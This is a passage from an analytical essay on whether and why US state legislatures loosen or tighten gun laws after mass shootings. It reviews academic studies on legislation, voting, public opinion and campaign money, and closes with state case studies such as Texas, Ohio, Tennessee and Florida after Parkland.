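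The comparison between states also misses any tightening that happens in every state at once, as may have happened after Sandy Hook. This gap is serious for tightening laws because the best-known waves of new restrictions were national.

### Shootings with ten or more deaths

Luca and colleagues report an exception in a footnote. After shootings that killed ten or more people, both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states passed significantly more laws tightening gun control. They found no such effect for less deadly shootings.

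Only 11 state-years in the data followed a shooting with ten or more deaths, so each party can have controlled only a few of them. The researchers don't report the size of the effect. They also tried several thresholds for the number of deaths, which raises the chance of a significant result by accident. The finding is still plausible, since four of the five shootings with the most television coverage, including Sandy Hook, killed more than ten people. Other states may also have tightened their laws after these shootings, so comparing states may understate the effect.

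According to the same footnote, the effects in general tend to be larger for deadlier shootings. For loosening laws, the estimate is larger for shootings with six to nine deaths than for those with four or five. A Republican-controlled legislature may therefore loosen its laws after an ordinary mass shooting, but both loosen some laws and tighten others after an exceptionally deadly one. An AI disaster would by definition do large-scale harm, so it might have more in common with the deadliest shootings. But 11 state-years are far too few to settle whether legislatures respond differently to those shootings.

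### What the counts leave out

Letting 18-year-olds buy handguns and stopping a county from suing a gun manufacturer each count as one loosening law, though a single far-reaching law, such as dropping the permit requirement for carrying a handgun, could matter more than several others together. If legislatures pass a lot of minor laws after a shooting to be seen to act, the count will overstate how much policy changed. The researchers looked for this by checking whether neutral laws, which tend to be minor, became more common after shootings. They estimated a 23% increase under Republicans, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large fall or a much larger rise.

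The analysis also leaves out laws that both tightened and loosened restrictions. The coders agreed on 79 of these, and there were probably more among the laws they disagreed about. Such a law is an obvious compromise for a legislature under pressure from both sides after a shooting. The best-known example, which the analysis would have excluded, is the law Florida passed in 2018 within weeks of the Parkland shooting.

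Florida's law would also have fallen outside the study's time window. The model measures the effect of a shooting only in the following calendar year, so a law passed in the same year as a shooting isn't counted as a response to it. For bills, the researchers checked that including the year of the shooting gave similar results, but they mention no such check for loosening and tightening laws. The model also leaves out responses that take two years. Texas dropped its handgun permit requirement in 2021, two years after the El Paso shooting, and a study with this design would have counted 2021 as a year unaffected by a shooting unless Texas had another mass shooting in 2020. If the quickest responses tend to be restrictions and the slower ones tend to loosen the law, as in these two cases, the one-year window could distort the comparison in either direction.

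The estimates by party group states only by who controls the legislature. The model adjusts for the governor's party, but it does not estimate a separate effect for Republican legislatures that face a Democratic governor, who can veto their bills.

### Earlier drafts and later evidence

The study's estimate of the loosening effect has changed between versions. Quartz's 2016 article on the first version, *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings*, put the increase in loosening laws at 75%. Luca and colleagues still gave 75% in a revision that October. By 2019 the figure was 115% in the text and 123% in the table. UCLA Anderson Review gives 120% for the 2020 journal version, so the table's estimate seems to have changed little in publication.

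The 2016 version already covered more than 20,400 bills, so a larger search for legislation does not explain the change. The change could have come from the list of shootings, the labels on the laws or the choice of controls, but the 2019 paper does not explain it. An increase of 75% is well inside the current interval. In every version, laws loosening gun restrictions became more common after shootings under Republicans, and there was no significant effect under Democrats. The exact size of the increase deserves little weight, because reasonable changes to the study can move it from 75% to 123%.

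Nobody appears to have independently replicated the loosening result or extended it past 2014. The study is now widely cited, often in the present tense, even though its data omit more than a decade of recent legislation.

The closest later work, Markarian's *Why Parkland, Not Pulse?* (2022), looks only at restrictions. It uses thirty years of state data to test whether the race of the victims affects how legislatures respond. The 2016 attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed nearly three times as many people as the Parkland shooting, also in Florida, but only Parkland led to changes in state gun law. Markarian estimated that each white person killed in a mass shooting led to 0.16 new restrictive laws in the same year, mostly in Democratic-controlled states, and that the deaths of people from racial and ethnic minorities had no effect on the number of restrictive laws.

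Taken at face value, this means a shooting that killed ten white people would lead to between one and two new restrictions, which seems to conflict with Luca and colleagues' finding of no extra tightening under Democrats. Both results could be right, because Markarian measured laws in the year of the shooting, counted them differently, and covered several years after 2014. An average over all mass shootings could also hide an effect if legislatures respond much more to some victims than to others. None of this tests whether Republicans loosen gun laws after shootings. Markarian found that Republican legislators successfully sponsored more gun laws after shootings that killed people of colour, but that total does not separate loosening from tightening.

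The politics of guns has also changed since 2014. Poliquin thinks the gun-control movement that grew after Sandy Hook is better funded and organised than its predecessors, and so better placed to push for restrictions after a shooting. If so, a study of recent years might well find extra tightening in Democratic-controlled states. UCLA Anderson Review cites the 2020 totals, 42 laws that tightened restrictions and 14 that loosened them, as a sign of the movement's success. But these totals alone are not evidence of a shift, because their ratio of three to one is close to the 2.8 to one in the coders' counts for 1990 to 2014. The comparison is rough, since the counting methods differ.

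Individual states, whose gun laws have diverged, provide better evidence of change. Everytown's *State-Level Firearm-Safety Laws at the Turn of the 21st Century* shows that between 1999 and 2023, the number of gun-safety laws rose from 45 to 112 in Illinois and fell from 42 to 23 in Arkansas. Those figures include changes unrelated to shootings, but they suggest that party control may matter even more now than during the study period.

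The data for an update already exist. According to ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, the Giffords Law Center rated more than 15,000 state gun bills from 2011 to 2022 by whether they would strengthen gun control, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Giffords judges bills by its own policy preferences, so a researcher would want to check its ratings. Both datasets cover 2011 to 2014, so the researcher could compare Giffords' ratings with the paralegals' labels for the same laws.

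## Why attention after a shooting helps the party in power

A mass shooting draws attention to guns whichever party runs the state. But between 1990 and 2014, only Republican-controlled legislatures clearly passed more laws loosening gun restrictions afterwards, so something about those states must have turned the attention into looser laws. Legislators or voters may have changed their minds, Republicans may have had more to gain from the issue, or gun-rights groups may have spent money to protect their position. Researchers have studied all of these possibilities, some much more directly than others.

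### Legislators rarely change how they vote

If a shooting convinced Republican legislators that more people should carry guns, their voting records ought to show it, but Chen and Kappelman found almost no change in the votes they studied, which ran from 2011 to 2022. They gave each legislator a yearly score on gun policy using a Bradley-Terry model, a method that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. In the model, the probability p that legislator i supports restrictions more than legislator j depends only on the gap between their scores:

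log(p / (1 − p)) = λᵢ − λⱼ

Chen and Kappelman then converted the scores to the scale of an existing measure of legislators' general ideology to make them comparable across years. A higher score means more support for looser gun laws.

In the first session after a shooting, the scores of the 90 legislators who had one in their district rose by 0.024, towards looser laws, relative to legislators who never had one. The 95% interval is −0.105 to 0.152 (standard error 0.065). Legislators' scores have a standard deviation of 0.732, so the interval excludes an average shift of more than about 0.14 standard deviations towards tighter laws or 0.21 towards looser ones. Scores fell by 0.004 among the 42 Republicans and rose by 0.061 among the 48 Democrats, and neither change was statistically significant. The result did not change when the study included everyone whose district lay within 100 miles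 of a shooting, which raised the number of affected legislators to 1,812. The affected districts also did not go on to elect people with different views on guns.

The standard deviation in these estimates covers both parties, which are far apart on guns, so the spread among Republicans alone must be smaller. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations might therefore be noticeable within one party. The estimates for particular kinds of shooting are much less precise. For example, only 11 of the legislators had a school shooting in their district, and the standard error for that group is 0.254.

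An average near zero could also result from legislators moving in opposite directions. Michigan Republicans shifted towards looser laws after shootings in their districts, and California Republicans shifted towards tighter ones. To test whether chance could explain such differences, Chen and Kappelman reran the analysis with each shooting assigned to randomly chosen legislators. Only 6 of the 48 real estimates fell outside the range that chance would usually produce, and about two or three would be expected to do so even if shootings had no effect.

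The best-known individual case is John McKinney, the Republican state senator for Newtown, Connecticut, who worked with Democrats on the strict gun law that followed the Sandy Hook shooting. His score fell from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.972 in 2012 and −0.997 in 2013. McKinney may well have done something unusual in 2013, but almost all of the fall came in 2012 and the shooting was not until 14 December of that year, so the scores can't show that it changed his votes.

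Chen and Kappelman's interviews with California legislators suggest why so few change their positions on guns. One Republican said party leaders had threatened that any public comment on gun control would cost a million dollars per tweet in the next election. The researchers could not confirm the threat, but they found that the legislator posted nothing about gun policy for 181 days after the shooting. In an article about the study, Kappelman and Chen add that many legislators already hold their party's furthest position on guns and can only move away from it. They interviewed only five people, all from the state where the parties are furthest apart on guns, so we can't tell from these accounts how common such pressure is elsewhere.

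### How the law can loosen while votes stay the same

A shooting can lead to looser gun laws even if no legislator changes their mind, because it can change which bills come up for a vote. For example, all 60 Republicans in a 100-member chamber might support letting teachers carry guns, but in an ordinary year the leaders have other priorities and never schedule the bill. After a school shooting they schedule it, and it passes 60 to 40, as it would have a year earlier.

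If Democrats controlled the chamber after the same shooting, the bill to arm teachers would never reach the floor. If control were split, one chamber might pass it and the other would ignore it. This fits the estimates by party, in which the number of gun bills jumped in Republican-controlled legislatures and hardly changed in split ones.

Changing a few legislators' minds is not always enough to pass a gun law. After the 2022 shooting in Uvalde, Texas, two Republicans in the state House, Sam Harless and Justin Holland, voted to advance a bill that would have raised the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles from 18 to 21. Kappelman and Chen point out that the bill died anyway.

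This explanation is an inference from two studies, neither of which tested it. Luca and colleagues classified laws, but not bills, as loosening or tightening gun rules, so they can't show whether bills to loosen the rules became more likely to get a vote after a shooting. Chen and Kappelman studied how legislators voted on the bills that reached them, but not how those bills got there. The periods covered by the two studies overlap only from 2011 to 2014.

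A rival explanation is that all the Republicans in a state come to favor looser laws more strongly together. Chen and Kappelman's method would probably miss this. Their model ranks legislators against one another, and they tie each state's scores to the measure of general ideology separately each year. If every Republican in a state moved by the same amount, most of the movement would disappear in that step. Their finding that legislators near a shooting don't move away from their colleagues is therefore weak evidence about whether a whole party moves.

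Legislators may also care more about a bill without changing how they vote. A legislator who has always supported arming teachers might start sponsoring bills, lobbying committee chairs and trading favours for a vote, which wouldn't affect their voting score. A researcher could use the Giffords ratings, which cover bills as well as laws, to check whether loosening bills in Republican-controlled states are more likely to reach the floor in the year after a shooting.

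Control of the agenda alone does not explain why shootings are followed by looser laws under Republicans but not clearly by stricter ones under Democrats. A Democratic majority could also use a shooting to pass restrictions that its members already support, yet the 1990–2014 data show no clear increase in such laws.

### Voters' opinions move little overall

Legislators might be following their voters. Two pairs of researchers used the same large national survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, to test whether a nearby shooting changes people's opinions about gun control, and reached different conclusions.

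Newman and Hartman's *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (2019) relies mainly on the 2010 survey answers of 55,400 people and the locations of 125 shootings. People who lived closer to a shooting were more likely to support stricter gun laws, whichever party they favoured. The relationship was stronger for shootings with more victims and faded with time. To check whether this was simply because shootings happen in more liberal places, Newman and Hartman also compared views on climate change, abortion, same-sex marriage and immigration, which were much the same among people near shootings as among everyone else.

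David Barney and Brian Schaffner instead reanalysed the part of the survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2010 and 2014. Researchers can use these repeated answers to see whether individuals change their views, without assuming that people in different places are otherwise alike. Schaffner's university reported in *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (Tufts Now, 2019) that they found no net change in support for gun control. After a shooting, Democrats became more supportive and Republicans became less supportive.

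The dispute is mostly about who counts as newly exposed to a shooting. Barney and Schaffner counted anyone who had a shooting nearby between interviews, even if there had been earlier ones nearby. Newman and Hartman (2019), in *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data*, replied that people who had already lived near a shooting might have changed their opinions then, and so would have little reason to change them again. Of the 2,592 people Barney and Schaffner's method counted as exposed, 70% had lived within 100 miles of another shooting in the previous ten years. Newman and Hartman conceded that their own first analysis of the repeated interviews had the same flaw.

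When Newman and Hartman left out people who had lived near a shooting in the previous five years, a new shooting raised the odds of supporting stricter laws by 27% in one model and 41% in another. The 27% increase was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Leaving out people who had lived near a shooting in the previous ten years should give an even cleaner comparison, but the increase in the first model then shrank to 5% and was not significant. This weakens their argument, though dropping so many people also makes the estimate less precise.

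Both pairs could be right, because Newman and Hartman's second analysis measures the effect of the first shooting near someone in several years, while Barney and Schaffner measured the effect of an additional shooting. Most people near a new shooting had been near one before, so Barney and Schaffner's estimate is closer to what legislators face. National opinion may be just as stable. *Mass Shootings Don't Boost Gun Control Support?*, a summary by PoliSciData, describes a panel survey of American adults taken straight after Sandy Hook that found no significant rise in support for gun control in any political or demographic group.

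Barney and Schaffner's result for Republicans could help explain the looser gun laws. If Republican voters want fewer restrictions after a shooting, their representatives have a reason to loosen the laws. But the result comes from a single survey panel, and Newman and Hartman's original study found no difference between the parties, so I would not put much weight on it alone.

### What people do after a shooting

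Legislators may judge what voters think more by letters, petitions and donations than by polls. People become much more active after well-publicised shootings. Reny and colleagues compared daily activity just before and just after 40 shootings or clusters of shootings. After the ten with the most news coverage, internet searches for "gun control" rose by an average of 2.18 standard deviations, and searches for "gun rights" by 1.86. Twitter posts about both also surged. Shootings with little coverage had almost no effect.

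Searches and posts rose on both sides, but petition signatures and donations to political action committees (PACs), which raise money to spend on elections, rose only on the gun-control side. Sales of flags with gun-rights slogans did not change. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with legislatures loosening gun laws.

The comparison of petitions is lopsided, however. The three gun-control petitions, all started in response to particular shootings, had about 758,000 American signatures in total. The two gun-rights petitions had about 42,000, and the larger of these closed in 2017. The data are also national, and a surge of signatures from Californians gives a Republican legislator in Texas little reason to change course.

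Timing may matter too. According to *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms*, interest in gun reform peaks in the four days after a mass shooting and then fades, while conservative gun owners vote reliably and punish politicians who move even modestly towards reform. By the time a legislature next meets, most of the people still contacting it about guns may be those who always do. This is plausible, but Reny and colleagues studied the days around each shooting, and nobody seems to have measured who contacts state legislators when the next session begins.

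### Elections give legislators little reason to move

Voters could also influence gun policy by punishing the party they blame. Yousaf estimated that mass shootings reduce the Republican vote share by about 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happen, but Hassell and Holbein attribute results like this to trends that began before the shootings.

Research on turnout is also divided. *Financial Firepower* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Hassell and colleagues, which found that school shootings had no measurable effect on turnout, voter registration or how incumbents fared in elections. But Kelsey Shoub and Kevin Morris found that mass shootings raised local turnout without changing how people voted for president, according to PsyPost's *Mass shootings increase local voter turnout but do not shift presidential choices*. They included any shooting within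 six months of the 2016 and 2020 elections in which at least four people were shot, even if nobody died. Those events are very different from fatal school shootings, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

None of this explains why Republicans would loosen the law. If Yousaf is right, Republicans lose votes because of shootings, which should make them more cautious. If Hassell and Holbein are right, shootings do Republicans no measurable harm at the next election, so they are free to loosen the law but have no new reason to do so.

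### Guns as a Republican issue

Voters often trust one party more than another on a particular issue. Political scientists use the term "issue ownership" for a party's reputation among its own voters for handling an issue well. A party in power has good reason to spend its time on the issues it owns, and a sudden burst of attention to one of them makes that more rewarding.

Luca and colleagues think this could explain their results, since Republicans appear to have owned gun policy during the period they studied. They give several reasons why a Republican legislature might respond more actively to a shooting. Republican voters tended to favour wider access to guns, and often argued that it reduces gun crime. They were also more likely than Democratic voters to take political action on guns. Gun-rights supporters also had much stronger organisations. According to research the paper cites,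 gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

*Approval of the National Rifle Association and political violence* cites research in which gun owners who belonged to the National Rifle Association (NRA) were more than twice as likely as other gun owners to contact public officials about gun policy. Chen and Kappelman's interviews suggest that Republicans are also under pressure from their own party, whose support they fear losing if they go against it.

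Republican legislators may now fear the gun lobby more than they need to. Giffords, a gun-control campaign group, argues in *The Gun Lobby’s Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed* that gun-rights organisations can no longer decide Republican primaries. It polled Texas Republicans about Senator John Cornyn, who had worked on the bipartisan gun law of 2022, and concluded that this work had not hurt him in his primary. But Giffords wants to persuade Republicans that they can safely support gun control, and its evidence is too recent to show that legislators were wrong to worry between 1990 and 2014.

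Unlike agenda control, issue ownership would explain why the two parties respond differently. Republican legislatures seem to pass more gun laws than Democratic ones even in years that don't follow a shooting, although the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). Democrats might have been as active if they had seen guns as a winning issue.

However, Luca and colleagues did not measure issue ownership. They suggested it as a theory that fits the pattern they found. A proper test would use polls on which party people trust more on guns, and check whether the response to a shooting changes with that trust.

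### A looser law as a response to a shooting

Even a party that owns an issue needs a proposal it can present as an answer to the event. After a mass shooting, Republicans can propose letting more people carry guns so that someone at the scene can stop the attacker. Chuck Brannan defended arming teachers in Florida this way, and after the Santa Fe shooting the Texas Republican Tony Tinderholt said that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns."

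The belief that more guns make people safer can affect policy even if it is wrong, as long as enough of the ruling party's voters and legislators hold it. *Demographic differences in perceived effectiveness for policies to prevent school shootings* cites polling in which support for arming teachers divided sharply along political lines, and reports that several states have passed permissive gun laws as a way to reduce school shootings. Many other disasters don't lend themselves to a similar belief. After an oil spill, for example, it would be hard to argue that putting more oil tankers at sea is the best protection.

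This explanation fits Birkland's revised theory of focusing events and what legislators in Florida and Texas have said. But politicians usually give public-spirited reasons for doing things they wanted to do anyway, so their statements don't show what persuaded them.

Nobody seems to have tested whether belief in armed defence affects which laws pass. One test would be to compare loosening laws that might help someone stop a shooter, such as arming teachers or making it easier to carry a handgun, with those that could not, such as protecting gun manufacturers from lawsuits. If only the first kind became more common after shootings, the belief would probably be having some effect. If both did, Republicans might simply be using the attention to pass whatever gun laws they had ready. Luca and colleagues recorded only whether a law tightened or loosened the rules, so their published results can't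 show which explanation is right.

### Gun ownership does not explain the pattern

Luca and colleagues did test a related idea. If legislators loosen gun laws because gun owners demand it, the response to a shooting should be stronger in states with more gun owners. They again measured ownership by the percentage of suicides that involve a gun.

Luca and colleagues then let the effect of a shooting vary with this percentage. When the model also allowed for party control, each extra percentage point changed the coefficient for loosening laws by −0.011 (standard error 0.013), which is slightly in the wrong direction for the theory and not statistically significant. Without party control, the change was 0.005 (standard error 0.003), which is in the expected direction but also not significant. They concluded that public support for guns is probably not the main driver.

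The test can't rule out a modest role for gun owners. Under the first estimate's 95% interval, a state where gun ownership is ten percentage points higher might have a response anywhere from about 30% weaker to 16% stronger. Ownership is also a poor measure of political pressure. Gun owners in one state might belong to an effective lobby that rings legislators every week, while just as many in another mostly hunt and ignore politics. The result does count against the simplest version of the theory, in which legislators loosen the law because many of their constituents own guns.

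### Money after school shootings

When an event makes a change more likely, interest groups sometimes act to prevent that change. Political scientists call this counter-mobilisation. If gun-rights groups respond to shootings by giving money to their allies, they might keep restrictions off the agenda.

The best evidence comes from campaign spending in US House elections. Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2026), in *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs*, found that after a fatal school shooting, gun-rights PACs increased their contributions to candidates in the affected district by 31%, and gun-safety PACs increased theirs by 20%. When the shooting was within two months of an election, the increases were 2,820% and 917%. Both sides concentrated on competitive districts, where the last election was decided by five percentage points or less. Their spending cancelled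 out, so the researchers could not detect any effect on who won.

Such districts account for only about 6% of House races. In the 2025 version, which linked 503 fatal school shootings to monthly contributions between 2000 and 2024, Baldwin and colleagues found no clear increase in gun-rights contributions in safer districts. In competitive districts, the increase depended on an election being near. Shootings more than four months before an election had an estimated effect of 0.051 on the logarithm of contributions, with a standard error of 0.120, so they may have had no effect.

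The percentages exaggerate how much money is involved. The 2025 version counts only large contributions, using a monthly threshold of $10,000, and the increase disappears when it includes small ones. Most months seem to have no large contribution, so the typical increase is from zero and has no clear meaning as a percentage. The number of large contributions is easier to interpret. It rose by 0.026 per district per month, or about one extra per district every three years. The rise was much bigger just before an election, but the thousands of per cent mainly reflect a very low starting point.

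The study's findings are hard to apply to the loosening laws. Baldwin and colleagues found no significant PAC response to mass shootings outside schools, and about 80% of the fatal school shootings in competitive districts killed exactly one person. Most of the shootings that attracted money were therefore not mass shootings, and PACs probably would not have responded to most of the mass shootings that Luca and colleagues studied.

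The response from individual donors is smaller but more widespread. *School shootings increase NRA donations* (Roemer) analysed 225,000 donations to the NRA's PAC and found that both the amount given and the number of donors rose substantially after school shootings. The study covered 131 shootings between 2000 and 2022, according to *NRA donations spike in counties that have experienced school shootings* (Wadman, 2023). Donations rose by an average of $970 a year in each affected county for four years, and the number of donors rose by up to 40%. Even if every shooting had been in a different county, the total would be only about $500,000 over more than two decades. The extra donors probably matter more than their money, since they may also write to their legislators and vote in primaries.

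Reny and colleagues found no jump in donations to the NRA's PAC after well-publicised mass shootings, but they looked for one in national daily totals. The increase Roemer found, $970 a year per county, is less than $3 a day and would be too small to see in those totals.

Companies react in the opposite way, but only briefly. Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Political Ties* that corporate PACs cut their contributions to Republican House candidates in competitive districts by 70.3% after a fatal school shooting. Contributions returned to normal within nine months, and companies did not give the money to Democrats instead. The PACs made no such cut in safe Republican districts. Republicans in safe seats therefore face little financial pressure from business to support gun control.

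All of these spending figures concern federal politics. Stanford University's *Study examines PAC contributions after school shootings* reports that the increase in spending by gun groups did not extend to neighbouring districts or statewide races, which is a reason to doubt that it reaches state legislative races. I know of no comparable study of those races. The same article says that gun-safety PACs began to respond as quickly as gun-rights groups only after the Parkland shooting in 2018. Gun-rights groups may therefore have been largely unopposed between 1990 and 2014, which would fit the pattern in the state laws.

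Donations that protect a candidate from pressure to restrict guns would explain why restrictions fail, but not why legislatures loosen the law. For that to happen, someone also has to decide that the aftermath of a shooting is a good time to pass a new gun law, and the studies of campaign money don't address that decision.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

The best-supported explanation is that a shooting changes what the majority party chooses to work on, while its members' views change little. This would account for the increase in bills, the steady votes and the lack of change under split control. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has tracked which bills get a vote after a shooting. But if this explanation is right, the law that follows a disaster depends largely on what the party in power already wanted.

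Issue ownership and the belief in armed defence are together the best available explanation for why Republicans used the attention more than Democrats did, and why they used it to loosen the law. Both fit what Republican legislators and voters say, but neither has been tested directly.

I rank organised money below these. Researchers have measured it more carefully than issue ownership, and gun groups clearly respond to fatal school shootings when a House seat is at stake. But the evidence comes from a different kind of election and mostly from a different kind of shooting.

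The evidence that changes in public opinion explain the looser laws is weaker. Surveys conflict, and most studies that find an overall shift find one towards gun control, which would lead to tighter laws. The least likely explanation is that individual legislators change their minds about guns after a shooting in their district. Chen and Kappelman tested this directly and found almost no change in either party.

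## States that loosened, states that tightened and states that did both

Individual cases show how a legislature got from a shooting to a new law, which the averages for 1990 to 2014 don't. Most of the well-documented cases are more recent than the study. The cases also show how easily a law that would have passed anyway can look like a response to a shooting.

### Texas

The Texas legislature meets for about five months in odd-numbered years, so a law can come long after the shooting that prompted it. Republicans have controlled both chambers since 2003.

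In May 2018 a student killed ten people at Santa Fe High School, near Houston. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, published a school safety plan within two weeks. It called for more armed staff in schools, but also asked the legislature to consider a red flag law. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, opposed the idea, and Abbott dropped it. In 2019 the legislature removed the per-school limit on marshals, who are school employees trained to carry a gun. Supporters argued that each district should decide how many it needed. Texas had created the marshal programme in 2013, so legislators already liked the idea, and the shooting probably affected the timing more than the outcome.

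On 3 August 2019 a gunman killed 23 people at the Walmart in El Paso. Four weeks later another gunman killed seven in Midland and Odessa, with a rifle he had bought from a private seller after failing a background check. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick said he was willing to defy the National Rifle Association and support background checks on gun sales between strangers, but the Texas legislature never passed them. When it next met, in 2021, it dropped the permit requirement for carrying a handgun, a policy known as permitless carry.

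Texas's 2021 permitless carry law is a weak example of a Republican state loosening its rules after a mass shooting, though Poliquin uses it as one. Legislators had proposed permitless carry in several earlier sessions, and the 2019 bill collapsed months before the El Paso shooting, after a gun-rights activist turned up at the homes of legislators, including the House speaker. Matt Schaefer, who sponsored the 2021 bill, argued that people should not need the state's permission to exercise a constitutional right, an argument that has little to do with mass shootings. Iowa, Montana, Tennessee and Utah passed similar laws the same year. The El Paso shooting did not stop the Texas bill, but there is little sign that it helped.

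Texas has since moved further from the red flag law Abbott floated in 2018. Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2025) reports that the state made it a felony to serve or enforce a red flag order against anyone in Texas.

### Ohio and Tennessee

A gunman killed nine people in Dayton, Ohio, on 4 August 2019, the day after the El Paso shooting. At a vigil, the crowd shouted at Mike DeWine, the Republican governor, to "do something". He proposed wider background checks and a way for courts to take guns from dangerous people, then offered a weaker version in October. The legislature, where Republicans had large majorities in both chambers, passed neither version.

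They loosened the law instead. DeWine signed a "stand your ground" law in January 2021, which removed the duty to retreat before using force in self-defence. In March 2022 he signed a permitless carry law, seven weeks before a primary in which he faced challengers to his right. In June he signed a law reducing the training that school staff need to carry guns at work.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State gun-control laws have surged after high-profile mass shootings* mentions Ohio's law on training armed school staff alongside Republican proposals made after the Uvalde shooting. The Ohio Senate passed the bill about a week after Uvalde, but the House had approved it the previous November. It was meant to get round a 2021 state Supreme Court ruling that armed school staff needed police-level training, which takes more than 700 hours. The new law required no more than 24. Its sponsor, Thomas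 Hall, is the son of an officer who was guarding an Ohio school when a student opened fire there in 2016. So that shooting helped inspire the law, but nobody died in it, and no study of mass shootings would count it. Uvalde may have hurried the final vote and certainly made the bill easier to explain.

In Tennessee, most of the loosening came before the shooting at the Covenant School in Nashville. WRAL's *After Mass Shootings, Republicans Expand Access to Guns*, a New York Times report from spring 2023, reports that Republican legislators had already let most residents carry loaded guns without a permit, over the objections of the state's sheriffs' association. By early 2023 they were considering bills to arm more teachers and to let college students carry guns on campus. On 27 March a shooter killed three children and three adults at the school.

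Immediately after the shooting, a Senate committee postponed its gun bills. Todd Gardenhire, a Republican senator, said this was out of respect for the victims. Bill Lee, the Republican governor, then asked for a law that would let courts temporarily disarm people who posed a threat. Some parents from the school lobbied for restrictions, and Lee called a special session for August. The Republican supermajority refused to pass his proposal and approved only minor measures, such as a tax exemption for gun safes and locks.

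The following April, the legislature passed a law that lets trained teachers and other staff carry concealed handguns in school. Ryan Williams, its House sponsor, said it would create a deterrent. The law appears to fit the pattern Luca and colleagues found, but the bill was older than the shooting. According to Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2024), Iowa, Nebraska, South Dakota and Utah also made it easier for school staff to carry guns that year. Iowa had had a fatal school shooting in January, but the other three had no comparable attack. The Nashville shooting may therefore have been used to justify a law that Tennessee was likely to pass at some point. The pause that followed the shooting may even have delayed the law.

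Tennessee also tightened its rules in small ways. It made juvenile records available for background checks in 2024 and, according to Giffords, banned devices that convert pistols into machine guns in 2025.

### The spread of permitless carry

The spread of permitless carry is the main reason to be cautious about these cases. Between 2020 and spring 2023, nine states dropped the permit requirement, bringing the total to 25, according to WRAL. Florida, Nebraska, Louisiana and South Carolina followed by the end of 2024. Almost all of these states had Republican legislatures. With so many states adopting the policy within a few years, some were bound to do so soon after a massacre.

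Georgia and Indiana, for example, passed permitless carry in early 2022. A gunman had killed eight people at three Atlanta-area spas in March 2021, and another had killed eight at a FedEx warehouse in Indianapolis a month later. The method used for 1990–2014 would count both laws as loosening in the year after a mass shooting. But Iowa and Montana had passed the same kind of law in 2021 without a massacre to respond to.

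Whether one party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office often mattered, as in Louisiana. The Republican legislature passed permitless carry in 2021, but the Democratic governor, John Bel Edwards, vetoed it. The legislature passed it again under his Republican successor, Jeff Landry, who signed it in March 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the number of states where one party held both chambers and the governor's office rose from 20 in 2002 to 37 in 2022. Some of the loosening since 2014 probably happened because this change removed opponents who could have blocked it.

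This trend does not account for the original result, because most of it came later. Giffords counted 23 states that adopted permitless carry in the nine years to 2024, after the study period had ended. An earlier wave, in which many states began requiring officials to issue a carry permit to anyone who met the basic conditions, did overlap with the study period, but Luca and colleagues' result held when they allowed each state its own trend. A list of Republican states that recently loosened their laws after a shooting does not adjust for such trends, so it is weak evidence that the pattern has continued.

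A Washington Post count, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2022 and based on data from the research group RAND, seems to contradict the pattern. It found that loosening laws tend to pass during lulls between famous shootings and become less common straight after them. In 2018 and 2019, after the massacres in Las Vegas, Parkland and Santa Fe, 18 states and Washington, D.C. passed 58 laws tightening gun control, while only seven states passed a law loosening it.

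But the Post's analysis looked at the whole country around a few notorious massacres, while Luca and colleagues' method leaves out nationwide responses. A famous massacre could make laws that loosen gun rules rarer everywhere for a year or two, even if a less famous mass shooting makes them more common in the Republican state where it happened. Alexander McCourt, a firearms policy expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the Post that some loosening is a response to shootings and some is part of a longer trend of deregulation.

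### Florida after Parkland

On 14 February 2018 a former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. Republicans controlled both chambers of the Florida legislature, and the governor, Rick Scott, was a Republican with a long record of signing laws that gun-rights groups wanted. Just over three weeks later, on 9 March, Scott signed an act that did the following:

- raised the minimum age for buying a rifle or shotgun from 18 to 21, the age that already applied to handguns bought from dealers
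- imposed a three-day waiting period on most purchases of long guns
- banned bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun
- created a red flag law
- set up a "guardian" programme, in which school districts could have trained staff carry guns, though most classroom teachers could not take part
- paid for more school security and mental health care

The legislature rejected a ban on assault weapons, which many of the surviving students had asked for. The act passed the Senate 20 to 18, so one senator switching sides would have defeated it. Some Republicans voted against the restrictions, and many Democrats voted against arming school staff. The sponsors presented the act as a school safety package, which let Republicans who disliked one part accept it because they wanted another.

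The shooting clearly changed the outcome in Florida, because the Republican legislature would not otherwise have raised the purchase age in 2018. It is less clear whether the shooting also caused the part of the act that loosened gun law, but bills to arm school staff had failed in Florida before.

The legislature then kept the restrictions but loosened other rules. In 2019 it opened the guardian programme to classroom teachers. This followed directly from Parkland, since a state commission that investigated the shooting had recommended arming teachers. In 2023 it passed permitless carry as part of the national trend. The bill passed three days after the Nashville shooting, but it had been moving for weeks.

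Republicans have also tried repeatedly to undo the 2018 restrictions. The state House voted more than once to lower the purchase age back to 18, but the Senate let the bills die. Giffords reports that attempts to repeal the red flag law failed in 2025, and its *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2026) reports that another bid to lower the age failed in 2026. The restrictions have lasted eight years under a party that usually opposes them. Giffords credits Democrats and campaigners, but it is equally likely that legislators find it easier to leave a law alone than to repeal it in front of the victims' families.

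### Connecticut, Maine and Virginia

Democrats controlled the Connecticut legislature when a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School on 14 December 2012. The following April the state expanded its ban on assault weapons, banned large magazines and required background checks for all gun sales. Some Republicans voted for the bill. Connecticut had banned some assault weapons since 1993 and was already fairly strict, so it might eventually have passed parts of the law even without the shooting. But a bill to ban large magazines had failed in 2011, which suggests that the shooting changed the outcome for the magazine ban.

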